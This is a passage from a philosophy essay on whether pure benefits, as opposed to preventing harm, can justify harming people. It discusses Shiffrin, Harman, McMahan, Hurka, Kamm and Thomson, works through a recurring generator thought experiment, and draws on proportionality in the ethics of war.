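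Shiffrin instead identifies harms with particular conditions. Her examples, as Singh reports in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, include broken limbs, disabilities, episodes of pain, significant losses and death. She thinks these conditions all open a gap between a person's will and her circumstances, making her experience "like that of an endurer as opposed to that of an active agent". On this view, benefits such as pleasure and knowledge belong on a separate scale, so it is not surprising that a large benefit fails to cancel a small harm.

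The MIT OpenCourseWare handout raises the question of whether this account makes it impossible to harm oneself voluntarily, since a condition someone chooses is not forced on her against her will. Shiffrin says that choosing to suffer a harm can partly or perhaps entirely close the gap between a person's will and her condition. That gap may therefore be much smaller for a climber who accepts frostbite to reach a summit than for someone whose rescuers left her in the snow, even though the damage to their toes is the same.

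A more serious difficulty for the asymmetry is that people can want pure benefits very badly. If Tara has longed for a lake since childhood, her circumstances conflict with her will, and she may feel that she is enduring the dry valley. Shiffrin could answer that pain and injury interfere with a person's agency in a way that an unfulfilled wish does not. That seems right about most wishes. But then what matters about harm is how much it interferes with running one's life, and some people in mild pain run their lives better than others who are merely bored.

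The handout also describes a way to keep the single scale and still give harms more weight. We choose a reference point, count each unit below it for more than a unit above it, and give units less weight the further they are from it in either direction. This produces a weak asymmetry, but the results depend on the reference point. If the reference point is the person's present level, Sam's loss gets the extra weight while Ruth's relief counts as an ordinary gain. If it is zero, Ruth's relief gets the extra weight and Sam's case counts the same as Tara's. Neither reference point gives the extra weight to both relief and loss prevention, so we still have to decide which of them matters. The rule also doesn't answer Shiffrin's second objection, though the handout raises the possibility that this is just a fact about human psychology rather than an objection.

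### The rescuer and the gold

Opponents of wrongful-life suits often use an example from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A rescuer can pull someone from the water only by breaking her arm. The rescued person should not get damages for the arm, and Feinberg argues that this is because breaking it did not really harm her, since the benefit of being rescued outweighed the injury. If parents who conceive a child with a painful condition are like the rescuer, the child should not get damages either.

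Shiffrin agrees about the rescuer but explains the case differently. In her view, the rescuer harms the swimmer but is justified because breaking the swimmer's arm saves her from the greater harm of drowning. Harman says the same about a surgeon who cuts open a patient to remove an appendix. The wound is a reason against operating, but preventing the worse pain and death that the patient would otherwise suffer is a stronger reason in favour. On this explanation, it matters what sort of good the rescuer achieves. Parents who conceive a child don't save her from anything, because nobody was in danger before conception.

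Shiffrin compares cases with the same injury but different goods to show that a pure benefit does not justify harm in the way that preventing harm does. It is permissible to burn an unconsenting person's arm if that will keep his face from being burned, but much less clearly permissible if it will make his face astonishingly attractive. She also thinks it would be wrong to break someone's arm without consent to give him a supernormal memory, encyclopaedic knowledge, twenty extra IQ points or the ability to drink heavily without ill effects.

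Her best-known case concerns a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with people on a nearby island. They don't need money, and he can reach them only from the air. In Singh's summary, he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, taking care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are pleased, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. He keeps the gold and may well be better off overall. Shiffrin still thinks he can demand damages from Wealthy, even if the risk of hitting anyone was very low, whereas the swimmer cannot demand them from her rescuer.

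Shiffrin concludes that it is generally permissible to cause someone a lesser harm to save him from a greater one, but not to cause him the same harm, without his consent, to give him a pure benefit. She allows that he might reasonably choose the harm for himself to get the benefit. She considers imposing burdens without consent morally problematic but not always wrong. She thinks people may have children, for instance, provided they commit to sharing or relieving the burdens that life will bring their children.

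Singh turns this into a stricter principle. He holds that one may knowingly cause a person non-trivial harm without her consent if and only if one reasonably expects to save her from some other harm, and the harm one causes is the lesser of the two. A promise of compensation makes no difference, because Singh doubts that anything done afterwards could make the original harm permissible. This is the strong form of the asymmetry, limited to cases in which the person harmed is also the one who gains. Shiffrin's own conclusion is weaker, because it leaves open whether a pure benefit might sometimes justify the harm.

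### Consent, risk and very large benefits

One reply to Shiffrin is that her cases differ in what the person would have agreed to. Almost anyone drowning would accept a broken arm to be saved, but Unlucky might well have refused to have an arm broken in exchange for a cube of gold. If so, the rescuer can appeal to *hypothetical consent*, meaning the consent someone would have given if asked, while Wealthy cannot. The difference between harm and benefit would then be only a rough guide to what people would accept.

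Shiffrin answers that the cases still seem different even if consent is equally likely in both. Suppose nine people in ten would accept a broken arm to be rescued, and nine in ten would accept one for perfect recall. If it still seems worse to break a sleeping stranger's arm to improve his memory than to rescue him, consent cannot be the whole explanation. The handout leaves open whether it does. Shiffrin also answers that benefits are a more personal matter, so it is harder to predict who would want them. This concedes that consent explains part of the difference, but she points out that the difficulty of prediction would also count against imposing the burdens of life on a child.

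Singh considers a version of the reply that appeals to paternalism. Parents may make teenagers stay in and study, which limits their freedom to provide benefits such as a better career. If hypothetical consent justifies that, it might justify other harms that provide benefits. Singh answers that the seriousness of the harm matters, and that being kept in on a Friday is not very serious. This answer protects his principle, which covers only non-trivial harm. For the same reason, the teenager example does not show whether a large pure benefit could justify a broken arm.

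Another reply is that Wealthy risks killing people. Gold dropped from a plane could easily crush someone's skull, and few people would accept that risk for money they don't need. His conduct would be reckless even if every cube landed on sand. The handout points this out and suggests that the case might look less clear without the risk. We can remove it by supposing that Wealthy has a machine that delivers gold safely to the doorstep but always breaks the recipient's arm cleanly. Using it on a sleeping islander still seems wrong. The memory and IQ examples, which mention no risk of death, support the same judgment. The reply does show, however, that the falling gold exaggerates the difference between rescue and benefit.

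The objection that Shiffrin's benefits are too small is harder to answer. Suppose Tara would stay at thirty if left alone, but breaking her arm would put her at minus thirty for two months and then at sixty for the next forty years. If one point for one year counts as one unit, she loses ten units and gains about 1,200. She is unconscious, the opportunity will be gone before she wakes, and there is no sign that she would object. Some people will still say that nobody may break her arm, but that is no longer obvious, and anyone who would allow it has given up the strong form for cases like this.

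In one of Harman's examples, an enormous benefit clearly does not justify the harm. A man survives imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp, and the experience deepens his character and understanding so much that his life goes better overall than it otherwise would have. He does not wish that it had never happened. His captors still wronged him, and Harman thinks they would have wronged him even if they had foreseen the benefit and acted for its sake. She distinguishes two ways in which a benefit can outweigh a harm: by being larger, so that the person is better off overall, and by making it permissible to cause the harm. A benefit can outweigh a harm in the first way without doing so in the second.

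But her example differs from surgery in more than the kind of good involved. Harman points out that the harms of the camp are so terrible that hardly anything could justify them, and she agrees that the imprisonment is wrong partly because of the lack of consent. She also thinks that ordinary parents may have children because the good things in a life outweigh the reasons against causing its ordinary harms. Coming into existence saves nobody from harm, so here pure benefits justify harming the person who receives them. Her considered view is that averting a worse harm justifies harm much more easily than accompanying benefits do, which is a weak asymmetry.

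### Harming one person for another's good

In Shiffrin's cases, the person harmed also receives the benefit, whereas the technician takes the neighbour's generator for the sake of others. Her principle may therefore seem to apply even more strongly to the technician. If Wealthy may not break Unlucky's arm to give Unlucky gold, then surely Wealthy may not break it to give the gold to somebody else, which would leave Unlucky with a broken arm and no gold.

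McMahan's account of justification lends this some support. He thinks an act that harms someone can be justified simply because it spares the same person a greater harm, which he calls a *compensated harm* justification. This standard is easier to meet than that of a lesser-evil justification, which requires a large surplus of good. If a benefit is too small or of the wrong kind to meet the easier standard, it is unlikely to meet the harder one.

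This inference can fail, however, if what makes it wrong to harm someone for his own good is absent when we harm him for the sake of others. One thing wrong with Wealthy's conduct is that he decides on Unlucky's behalf what is worth a broken arm. Shiffrin appeals to a liberal principle against that sort of paternalism. But taking the neighbour's generator is not paternalistic, because nobody claims that it is good for him. He can still complain that he didn't consent, but that complaint is just as strong in *Relief* as in *Top-up*, so it cannot explain why one taking is easier to justify than the other. The minds, for their part, may have asked for the richer environment, in which case there is no doubt that they want it.

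Whether Shiffrin's principle extends to harming one person for others therefore depends on why it is true. It does extend if the reason is that harm is more serious than missing a benefit, because pain is equally serious for the minds whoever owns the generator. But if the reason is people's authority over their own lives, the principle doesn't tell us which goods justify harming someone for others. Shiffrin's answer about hypothetical consent suggests that she relies at least partly on seriousness, since she thinks the difference between averting harm and giving a benefit remains when consent is equally likely. However, she does not apply the principle to harming one person for another, and it would be a mistake to read that claim into her examples.

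Harman comes closer to doing so in a later version of the radioactive waste case, in which the lax policy also makes the population grow faster. We can suppose that it causes ten thousand extra people to live good lives and gives a thousand people serious illnesses, so that most of those who benefit are not harmed. Harman thinks adopting the policy is still wrong because the extra good lives do not justify the illnesses, even though the benefits are larger in total. She says it would be different if the alternative were tragic, for example if humanity could avoid the illnesses only by dying out. She thinks the loss to people already living could then justify having children who would suffer from the illnesses.

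Harman's verdict fits the asymmetry, since a tragedy can justify what a larger amount of happiness cannot. But the happiness belongs to people who would otherwise never exist, which weakens the verdict as evidence for the asymmetry. Many people think there is no reason to create someone just because she would be happy, and they could agree with Harman about the waste without thinking that benefits to existing people count for less than preventing harm. Harman also frames the case in terms of reasons against harming and does not rely on rights. McMahan thinks that much greater economic benefits to some people can justify economic harms to others.

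### Saving a life

McMahan thinks a pure benefit can justify harming the person who receives it, even if pure benefits weigh less than preventing corresponding harms. He cites Shiffrin as someone who is sceptical, and his main objection to Shiffrin's kind of asymmetry is about saving lives. "To save someone's life", he argues, is to let the person go on having pure benefits, not to prevent an intrinsic harm, meaning something bad in itself like pain. Yet a rescuer may clearly break the person's arm to save their life.

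He also points out that we use pure benefits to compensate people for losses, as courts do when they award money for an injury. This point is less persuasive. Someone who steals a bicycle and later gives the owner a better one may have compensated her fully, but he still wasn't entitled to take it. Shiffrin can accept that gold would compensate Unlucky for his broken arm and still deny that Wealthy was permitted to break it.

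The point about saving lives is much harder to dismiss. McMahan makes it about harming and benefiting the same person, but it also applies to harming one person to benefit another. Imagine a man asleep in a house that is filling with gas. He will die painlessly unless a passer-by takes a ladder from a neighbour's shed and opens his window. If he lives, he will have twenty more years at sixty. Death would deprive him only of this future happiness, since he would never be in pain or even discontented, but it is plainly permissible to take the ladder. Similarly, the case for turning the trolley would hardly change if the five people on the track would die instantly and feel nothing. If pure benefits never justify infringing a right, and saving a life only preserves pure benefits, then the trolley case, the standard example of a lesser-evil justification, provides no such justification.

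One answer is that death is a harm in itself. Both Shiffrin and Harman include it in their lists of harms, so on their accounts the passer-by averts a harm and the case is consistent with the asymmetry. But they must explain why death belongs on the list. If death is bad because it deprives people of good years, the defender of the asymmetry is counting one kind of missed benefit as a harm and must explain why others do not count. Shiffrin's account suggests that death is a harm instead because it overrides a person's will more completely than anything else can. That may be true, but it does not by itself explain why dying with fifty good years ahead seems so much worse than dying with one good week ahead.

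Harman's explanation is that a healthy life includes a normal lifespan, so an early death falls short of the standard. This works if the sleeping man is sixty, but not if he is ninety-five. Saving him at that age would give him years beyond the normal span, which on this explanation look like a pure benefit, yet the passer-by may surely take the ladder to save him too.

A better account may be that death is a harm because it is a loss. The man of ninety-five was going to have more years, and the gas would take them away. On this account, saving him is like repairing Sam's dam. McMahan gives an example that supports treating such losses as special. In one case, someone kills a person of sixty who would have lived happily to eighty. In another, someone with the same motive creates a person who will live to sixty instead of a different person who would have lived to eighty. Both acts result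 in twenty fewer good years of life, but the killing is worse for someone who would have lived those years, and it seems much more seriously wrong.

The example distinguishes a person losing good years from no one ever having them, but the asymmetry needs a distinction between a person who loses a good and a person who exists but never gets it. A girl with a heart defect makes this distinction look less important. She has had the defect from the start and was never going to live past ten, but an operation would give her another seventy years. She isn't about to lose a long life she had been on course to live, yet saving her still seems to be the sort of good that can justify taking a ladder. Harman's appeal to a normal lifespan explains only the girl's case, and the appeal to loss explains only the old man's. A defender could accept both explanations, but we could then fairly ask what early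 death and loss have in common that missing a benefit lacks.

If losses count as harms, protecting people who are very well off can also justify infringing someone's rights. Preventing a fall from a thousand to 970 would justify it as much as preventing Sam's fall from sixty to thirty, yet Tara, at thirty, could not claim the same thirty points. The minds whose mains supply has failed could use the neighbour's generator to keep their richer environment, while the minds in *Top-up* could not use it to acquire one. This favours whoever had the good luck first, and Shiffrin's own question about people who end up in identical positions counts against it. But she includes significant losses among the harms, so she would have to explain what makes a loss significant other than its size.

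The remaining answer is to give up the strong form and keep the weak one, as McMahan does. Saving a life is then a pure benefit so large that it can justify infringing a right even when discounted. But the discount can make saving a life count for less than relieving pain. Saving the sleeping man gives him twenty years at sixty units a year, or 1,200 units. If pure benefits count for a tenth of their size, saving him counts for 120. Relieving somebody of five years of pain at minus thirty units a year counts for the full 150. A passer-by could then infringe some rights to end the pain but not to save the man's life, which many people would find hard to accept.

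A smaller discount avoids this result. If pure benefits count for half, saving the man counts for 600 and easily outweighs ending the pain. But a smaller discount also gives the neighbour less protection from a super-beneficiary. So anyone who wants both to give saving lives its full weight and to protect the neighbour still needs a reason to treat death differently from other ways of missing out on happiness.

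## Which kinds of good can justify harm to others

If benefits merely count for less than preventing harm, a large enough benefit can still justify as much harm as a rescue can. Another view is that some kinds of good cannot justify certain harms, however great the good. Philosophers have debated this view most thoroughly in the ethics of war, where they disagree about which of a war's good effects count in its favour.

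Their disagreement bears on the neighbour's generator because wars harm people who have done nothing to lose their rights. A bomb aimed at an arms factory may also kill people who live nearby. They have not consented and are not liable, so anyone who defends the bombing must show, as the technician must, that it does enough good to outweigh the harm to them. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Thomas Hurka (2005) points out that the morality of war closely parallels the morality of self-defence. He uses judgments about individuals to support claims about war, though he calls such reasoning suggestive, not decisive. We need the same caution in arguing from war to individuals, because a ban on counting certain goods against deaths may not apply when the only loss is a freezer of food.

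### Hurka's restriction on relevant goods

Just war theory, the traditional account of when wars are permissible, says that a war needs a just cause, such as resisting aggression, and that its destructiveness must not be out of proportion to the relevant good it does. Hurka rejects the simplest view, which he finds in the work of James Turner Johnson, that all the good counts. He imagines a country that has a just cause for war and is also in a recession that the war would end, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. He thinks the economic benefits could not make an otherwise disproportionate war permissible, because "killing cannot be justified by merely economic goods". He says the same about scientific research that a war might speed up, and about the satisfaction of soldiers who are tired of training and eager to fight.

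In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), Hurka considers the reply that these goods are too small to matter beside thousands of deaths. He says the soldiers' pleasure may be trivial, but ending a worldwide recession is not, and it still does not seem to justify war.

In Hurka's example, a country already has a just cause for war, and he denies that economic growth can make up even a small shortfall in proportionality. This is a stronger claim than that a country may not go to war to get richer. If it takes 1,000 units of good to outweigh the civilian deaths, and stopping the aggression provides 990, economic growth cannot provide the other ten, even if it is worth a million.

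Similar judgments seem right outside war. Suppose a woman can stop a thief from escaping with her handbag only by driving over a bystander's foot. She may not do it, because the handbag is not worth a crushed foot. She still may not do it if someone is filming the chase and the film will delight a million viewers.

Hurka holds that only the goods contained in a war's just causes count towards its proportionality. He distinguishes *sufficient* just causes from *contributing* ones, following McMahan and Robert McKim. A sufficient just cause, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide, can by itself meet the requirement that a war have a just cause. A contributing cause cannot, but it becomes a legitimate further aim once there is a sufficient cause, and achieving it then counts in the war's favour. Hurka thinks most people would say that the Taliban's repression of Afghan women did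 not by itself give other countries a just cause for war. But once the Taliban had harboured terrorists, the prospect of improving Afghan women's lives helped to make the war proportionate. He compares this to criminal punishment. A court may not imprison someone merely because he is likely to commit a crime, but if he has already committed one, it may adjust his sentence to prevent other crimes.

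Pure benefits could in principle work like contributing causes, which cannot justify an infringement by themselves but can help to justify one once there is some harm to prevent, though Hurka does not suggest this. On his view, economic growth and scientific progress are not contributing causes, and those that are depend on an enemy's wrongdoing, as a longer sentence depends on a crime. McMahan and Hurka disagree about how closely the wrongdoing must be connected with the further aim, and Hurka defends the more permissive view in *Liability and Just Cause* (2007). On either view, the neighbour has done nothing that could count as the required wrongdoing.

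Hurka admits that he can find no feature that all contributing causes share. They are "just the items on a list", with some intuitive limits on what can be added. This makes his rule hard to apply outside war, because we cannot tell from a list why other causes are left off it.

### Boosting an economy and protecting it

The only economic good that Hurka counts in a war's favour is preventing damage caused by unjust aggression. If a country lawfully shut off its own oil exports and this threatened to push the world's economy into recession, Hurka thinks that preventing the recession would not count in favour of a war. But if Iraq had occupied both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in 1990 and stopped all their oil production, preventing the resulting economic damage would have counted.

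This differs from the asymmetry between preventing harm and conferring benefits, though the two look alike. A war to keep oil flowing after a lawful cut-off would prevent a harm, yet Hurka excludes the good it would do. The economic damage is relevant in the Iraqi case because somebody is inflicting it unjustly. Hurka's rule therefore excludes some prevented harms as well as pure benefits. If we applied it directly to the generator, it would rule out the taking even in *Relief*, since nobody commits an injustice when software fails.

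The end of a recession is also not clearly a pure benefit. Someone who has been out of work for two years and can't heat her home is badly off, much as Ruth is, and an economic recovery may end her hardship. The recovery is a benefit on the historical account of harm, but on a noncomparative account part of it consists in removing harm. Hurka's examples of art and of soldiers' enjoyment are more clearly pure benefits, but they are also the easiest to dismiss as trivial.

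In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka suggests another explanation of why preventing the Iraqi oil shock would count. He tentatively proposes that economic goods count if they are "causally downstream" from the just cause, but not if they result only from the means to it. Keeping oil prices down would count because it results from liberating the oilfields, which is part of achieving the just cause, while ending a recession through military spending would not, because the spending is only a means. Hurka supports this with the example of the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians. The coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait helped make the Accords possible, but assembling it was only a means of liberating Kuwait, so he thinks most people would deny that progress towards peace counted in favour of the war. The proposal has exceptions, since Hurka thinks citizens' pleasure in a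 victory is irrelevant even when it results from achieving the just cause.

This proposal would let some pure benefits count in the case of the minds. Suppose ending a mind's pain raises it from minus ten to zero, and it then rises to ten because it can enjoy music again. The second ten units result from the relief, so they would help to justify taking the generator, but ten units that spare current gave to a contented mind next door would not. The proposal would also allow a rescuer to count the happy years that follow a rescue, which is hard to explain on the strong form of the asymmetry. But it isn't obvious why the neighbour's right should depend on whether the enjoyment results from relieving pain or from spare current.

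The restriction applies mainly to goods. Hurka thinks that damage to the economy counts against a war, but that a boost to the economy does not count in its favour, except in cases like the Iraqi one. He thinks the pain of soldiers who do not want to fight also counts against a war, while the pleasure of those who do is irrelevant.

### Why McMahan withdrew the No Sense Argument

McMahan once defended a stricter limit on which goods count. In *Just Cause for War* (2005), he describes a country that coerces women into wearing veils. He supposes that ending this oppression is not important enough to justify killing, but that war against the country has some other just cause and would also reduce the oppression. He argues that it "makes no sense" for an aim that cannot justify killing to help justify an activity that necessarily involves killing, so the reduction in oppression cannot count in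 the war's favour. Kamm, following Hurka, calls this the No Sense Argument.

The argument is weak as it stands, because something that is not enough by itself can still contribute, as ten pounds can go towards a hundred-pound coat. McMahan gave up the argument in his 2009 book *Killing in War*, and in 2014 he explained its two main mistakes more fully. One was to overlook how wrongs can combine. He imagines a government that censors the press, restricts religion, rigs elections and forces people into jobs. Its members might not be liable to be killed to end any one of these abuses. But each member shares responsibility for many abuses and is liable to some harm for each, and together those harms may be as bad as death.

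The other mistake, which matters more for the neighbour, is that McMahan had not distinguished wide proportionality from *narrow proportionality*. Narrow proportionality limits the harm someone may inflict on a person who is liable to harm. A soldier fighting for an aggressor may be liable to be shot to stop the aggression, but he cannot be liable to be shot to revive a depressed economy, because he is not responsible for the depression. The economic recovery therefore cannot count towards a justification for shooting him that is based on his liability. McMahan keeps the No Sense Argument for this purpose but calls it trivial, since it follows from what liability means.

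This reasoning does not apply to the civilians who live beside the factory. Their deaths need a lesser-evil justification, which does not depend on what they are responsible for, and McMahan sees no reason why only the goods in the just cause should count towards it. The neighbour is in the same position as those civilians. He isn't responsible for the pain in *Relief*, and he isn't responsible for the contented minds' lack of a richer environment. So if it is wrong to take his generator to make those minds happier, his lack of responsibility cannot be the reason.

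### Economic gains against economic losses

McMahan also challenges Hurka's treatment of economic benefits. Suppose people could foresee that America's entry into the Second World War would harm many Americans economically but bring far greater economic benefits to others. The losses would count against going to war, as Hurka would agree, but McMahan thinks the gains could outweigh them even if the losers never received compensation. He doesn't think the winners and losers need to be fellow citizens, since gains to French civilians could also outweigh losses to British ones.

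Hurka's restriction can lead to an odd result. Suppose the good of liberating a conquered country is one unit more than is needed to justify the civilian deaths. The war would also cost some farmers two units of income and bring some shopkeepers two thousand. If the farmers' losses count and the shopkeepers' gains do not, the war's economic effects make it disproportionate, although they are overwhelmingly good. Hurka could answer that the war does not harm the economy as a whole, so there is no economic evil to count. But this answer allows the shopkeepers' gains to cancel the farmers' losses, which is McMahan's point.

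In *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, McMahan (2016) says that if the people who lose income are the same people who gain it, gains of equal size may be enough. If they are different people, the gains must be substantially greater, "even when the benefit consists in the prevention of harm". So he applies the demanding lesser-evil standard both to benefits and to preventing harm. He leaves open here whether benefits need a larger surplus than preventing harm does, though elsewhere he thinks that pure benefits may weigh less.

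None of this implies that a country may kill people to end a recession. McMahan agrees with Hurka and Kamm that some of a war's good effects do not weigh at all against the harms it causes, "or at least against certain types of harm". He thinks other good effects count, but less than equally large goods of a different type. This is because, in his view, whether and how much a good effect counts is mostly a question of justice in distributing harms and benefits among people who may not deserve the benefits and are not liable to the harms.

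For reasons of justice, harms as well as benefits sometimes don't count. McMahan notes that an aggressor's success may be good for the aggressor but cannot offset what the victims suffer. Similarly, Hurka thinks that the sadness an aggressor's citizens would feel at defeat is no reason against defeating them, even though sadness is bad for them and victory would prevent it. Some goods therefore don't count because they depend on injustice. The happiness of the contented minds in *Top-up* depends on no injustice, except perhaps the taking of the generator, and an opponent of the asymmetry will say that whether the taking is unjust is what is in dispute.

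An example from McMahan's 2016 chapter is closer to the generator cases. One state is suffering a famine, and an adjacent state could relieve it only by imposing great hardship, though not starvation, on its own people. McMahan supposes that the adjacent state is therefore justified in refusing to help, but he thinks the starving state might still be justified in seizing the food by force. The example doesn't require that anyone caused the famine unjustly, and the people who lose their food are not liable to lose it, so the case is a version of *Relief* involving states.

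In a variant of the example, *Top-up*, the first state is comfortable and wants the food for a festival that would make its people much happier. The seizure then seems indefensible, even if the festival would do as much good as ending the famine. McMahan does not discuss this version, and most of us would find it hard to imagine a festival that did so much good. But this comparison keeps the loss and the people who bear it the same, unlike a comparison between ending a recession and stopping an aggressor.

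### Kamm on aims and conditions

Kamm thinks that whether a good counts towards justifying harm can depend on its role in the decision to act. *Ethics for Enemies* (Kamm 2011) examines how the harms of war can be proportionate to achieving a just cause together with other goods the war would bring. Kamm distinguishes between the *aims* of an action and the *conditions* on which someone performs it. A shopkeeper might move to larger premises to sell more, but only because the move will also shorten her walk to work. Selling more is her aim, while the shorter walk is a condition, because she wouldn't move without it but isn't moving to get it. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kamm thinks additional goods might help to make a war proportionate if they are conditions of fighting it, but not if they are aims.

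McMahan discusses Kamm's case *Outweighing Help the Aggressor*. Suppose, for example, that a just cause is important enough to justify killing 100 enemy civilians as a side effect, but achieving it would kill 120. The attack would also save 200 other enemy civilians. Kamm tentatively concludes that the attack is permissible because, although the soldiers are fighting for the just cause, saving the 200 can help to justify the 20 deaths beyond the limit.

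Now suppose a second attack would also achieve the just cause. It would kill 100 civilians, twenty fewer than the first attack, but would not save the 200 people. Kamm thinks the soldiers must choose the second attack. On her view, other goods can help justify harm that the just cause makes necessary, but soldiers may not cause additional harm to achieve more of those goods.

McMahan doubts that the distinction between aims and conditions explains this. He finds it strange that a good should count for less because someone intends it. If anything, intending to save 200 people seems better than merely refusing to act unless they will be saved. He instead explains the difference between the two attacks by how the soldiers would cause the twenty additional deaths. If they choose the first attack when the second is available, their only reason is to save the 200, so he thinks they would be using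 the twenty deaths as a means. That is harder to justify than causing deaths as a side effect, but he thinks it might still be permissible because 200 is so much larger than twenty. If soldiers could justify killing 100 people for the just cause and, in a separate act, another twenty for the rescue, he thinks they may do both in one act.

Hurka also thinks Kamm is too restrictive. In *Kamm on Intention and Proportionality in War* (2014), he argues that aims such as disarming an aggressor and deterring future aggression can justify harms beyond those the original just cause requires. Kamm replied to both critics in *Response to Six Critics* (2014).

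It can also be hard to tell an aim from a condition. Kamm imagines that Germany is committing genocide in Norway, and that a country called Weden goes to war with Germany only because Norway will reward it with favourable access to oil. She holds that stopping the genocide is a condition of Weden's war and not something Weden intends. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Weden needs to stop the genocide to get the oil, and so intends to stop it as a means. The objection is about whether soldiers need the right intentions, but it also raises a problem for proportionality, because if a good counts only when nobody is aiming at it, we need to be able to tell whether somebody is aiming at it.

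The additional good in *Outweighing Help the Aggressor* is saving lives, so the case does not show what Kamm would say about pure benefits, but we can extend the distinction to them. Suppose it takes ten units of good to justify overriding the neighbour's claim, and the technician can relieve only eight units of pain. The same current would also make some contented minds happier. If he is taking the generator to relieve the pain, and goes ahead only because the contented minds will gain too, their gains could make up the missing two units. But if taking a smaller generator would relieve the same pain and spoil less food, he could not justifiably take the larger one to make the contented minds happier. In *Top-up* he could not justifiably take the generator at all, since making contented minds happier is his only aim.

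This extension gives pure benefits some weight without allowing anyone to infringe a right solely for their sake, but it is easy to abuse. If one mind in the building had a slight headache, the technician could take the generator to cure it and count a thousand units of enjoyment in the other minds as the rest of the justification. Kamm's war case does not have this problem, because the just cause by itself justifies 100 of the 120 deaths. Anyone who extends her view to benefits would need to require that preventing harm by itself justify a similar share of the infringement.

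### A filter, a discount and a like-for-like rule

We can draw three models from this debate of how pure benefits count. A *filter* gives them no weight, as in the strong form of the asymmetry. A *discount* gives them a fraction of their full weight, as in the simplest weak form. A *like-for-like* rule gives them full weight, but only against losses of a comparable kind. Under this rule, greater comfort for some people can outweigh lost comfort for others but not pain or injury, while relieving pain can outweigh losses of either kind.

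To compare the models, suppose the neighbour's generator also runs a pump that controls his lodger's pain. If the generator were taken, the neighbour would lose two units of good in spoiled food and the lodger would suffer ten units of pain. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that overriding a claim requires five times as much good as its holder would lose, and that gains in different minds can be added together. Overriding the neighbour's claim then requires ten units and overriding the lodger's requires fifty, for a total of sixty. The generator would relieve eight units of pain in some minds and give others a hundred units of extra enjoyment. The discount counts enjoyment at a tenth of its size.

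| | Filter | Discount | Like-for-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case as described | Forbidden (8 is less than 60) | Forbidden (8 + 10 is less than 60) | Forbidden (8 is less than the 50 needed for the lodger's pain) |
| No lodger, so only food is lost | Forbidden (8 is less than 10) | Permitted (8 + 10 is more than 10) | Permitted (8 + 100 is more than 10) |
| The lodger is there, and super-beneficiaries gain 1,000 units of enjoyment | Forbidden (8 is less than 60) | Permitted (8 + 100 is more than 60) | Forbidden (8 is less than 50) |

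If the technician could relieve sixty units of pain, the taking would be permissible under all three models. The models differ only when the justification depends partly on enjoyment.

Hurka's rule is a filter, though it excludes more than pure benefits and allows some economic goods. But he excludes the economic recovery because it cannot justify *killing*, and someone could accept that and still think the recovery can justify smaller losses. His reason therefore supports a like-for-like rule at least as well as a filter. A filter implies that the shopkeepers' gains cannot outweigh the farmers' losses, however much larger the gains are. It also has the same difficulty with saving lives as the strong form.

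McMahan's remarks that some goods have less weight than others, and that pure benefits may be among them, support a discount. But no fixed discount explains Hurka's judgment about the recession. Even if economic benefits counted for only a hundredth of their size, a large enough recovery would justify killing, whereas Hurka holds that the size of the recovery is irrelevant. Capping the total weight of benefits would avoid this problem, but the cap would have to let benefits outweigh the loss of a freezer of food without letting them outweigh a death. In practice, it would work much like a like-for-like rule.

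*Just Cause for War* states the like-for-like rule most clearly, and McMahan presents it there as a challenge to his own argument. Perhaps goods that cannot justify killing or maiming can still be weighed against a war's lesser harms. If there were twice as many of these goods as lesser harms, half of them would cancel the harms and the rest would not count. Similarly, in the lodger's case, ten units of enjoyment offset the spoiled food and the other ninety do not count. McMahan doubted that anyone could sort the effects of a war so finely, and thought the rule might make little practical difference. Sorting is easier with one generator and two losses. His later example of economic gains and losses fits the rule well, though he does not adopt it as a general theory. Kamm's distinction favours none of the three models, because it concerns the agent's reasons for acting, not the kind of good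 the action produces.

The like-for-like rule fits the judgments about war best, because it explains how economic growth could justify some people's loss of income without justifying anybody's death. But it does not support the asymmetry in *Top-up*. The neighbour loses only food, so if extra enjoyment is comparable to spoiled food, enough of it permits the taking. Someone who thinks the taking is wrong however much the minds would enjoy it must either deny that the two are comparable or look for another explanation.

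It is also hard to say what makes two goods comparable. People can use money to buy almost anything, including medicine, so part of the benefit of a large economic recovery might be lives saved. If those lives count, economic growth could justify killing. Hurka's causal proposal would exclude them when the growth comes from military spending, but the like-for-like rule gives no reason to exclude them.

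A rule that goods are comparable only if they are of the same type seems too strict. Pleasure could then never outweigh pain, so if taking the generator would interrupt the lodger's pump for a second and make her wince, no amount of enjoyment could justify it. If goods are instead comparable when they matter equally to the people who receive them, enough enjoyment can outweigh a wince. But a super-beneficiary's enjoyment might matter to it as much as a weekend of pain matters to the lodger, and the rule would no longer protect her.

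## Redirecting a threat compared with producing a good

The asymmetry might come from how the harm is brought about rather than from the kind of good it serves. A bystander who turns the trolley redirects an existing danger from some people to others. When people are contented but could be happier, there is no danger to redirect. If redirecting a threat were the only permissible way to inflict grave harm on an innocent person, pure benefits could never justify such harm, and we would not need to decide how much happiness is worth.

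### Thomson's distributive exemption

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, asks why a bystander may turn the trolley but a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man to save five patients. In Philippa Foot's original case, the choice belonged to the trolley's driver. Foot thought the driver may turn the trolley and the surgeon may not operate because killing is worse than letting die. The driver must kill either five people or one, while the surgeon must either kill one or let five die. But the bystander, like the surgeon, kills nobody if he does nothing, so Foot's answer would forbid him to turn the trolley.

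The surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not, but this doesn't explain why only the bystander may act. Thomson imagines that the side track loops back to the main line, so the trolley would reach the five from the other direction if the man's body did not stop it. The bystander then needs the man as much as the surgeon needs his patient, yet Thomson thinks the bystander may still turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference.

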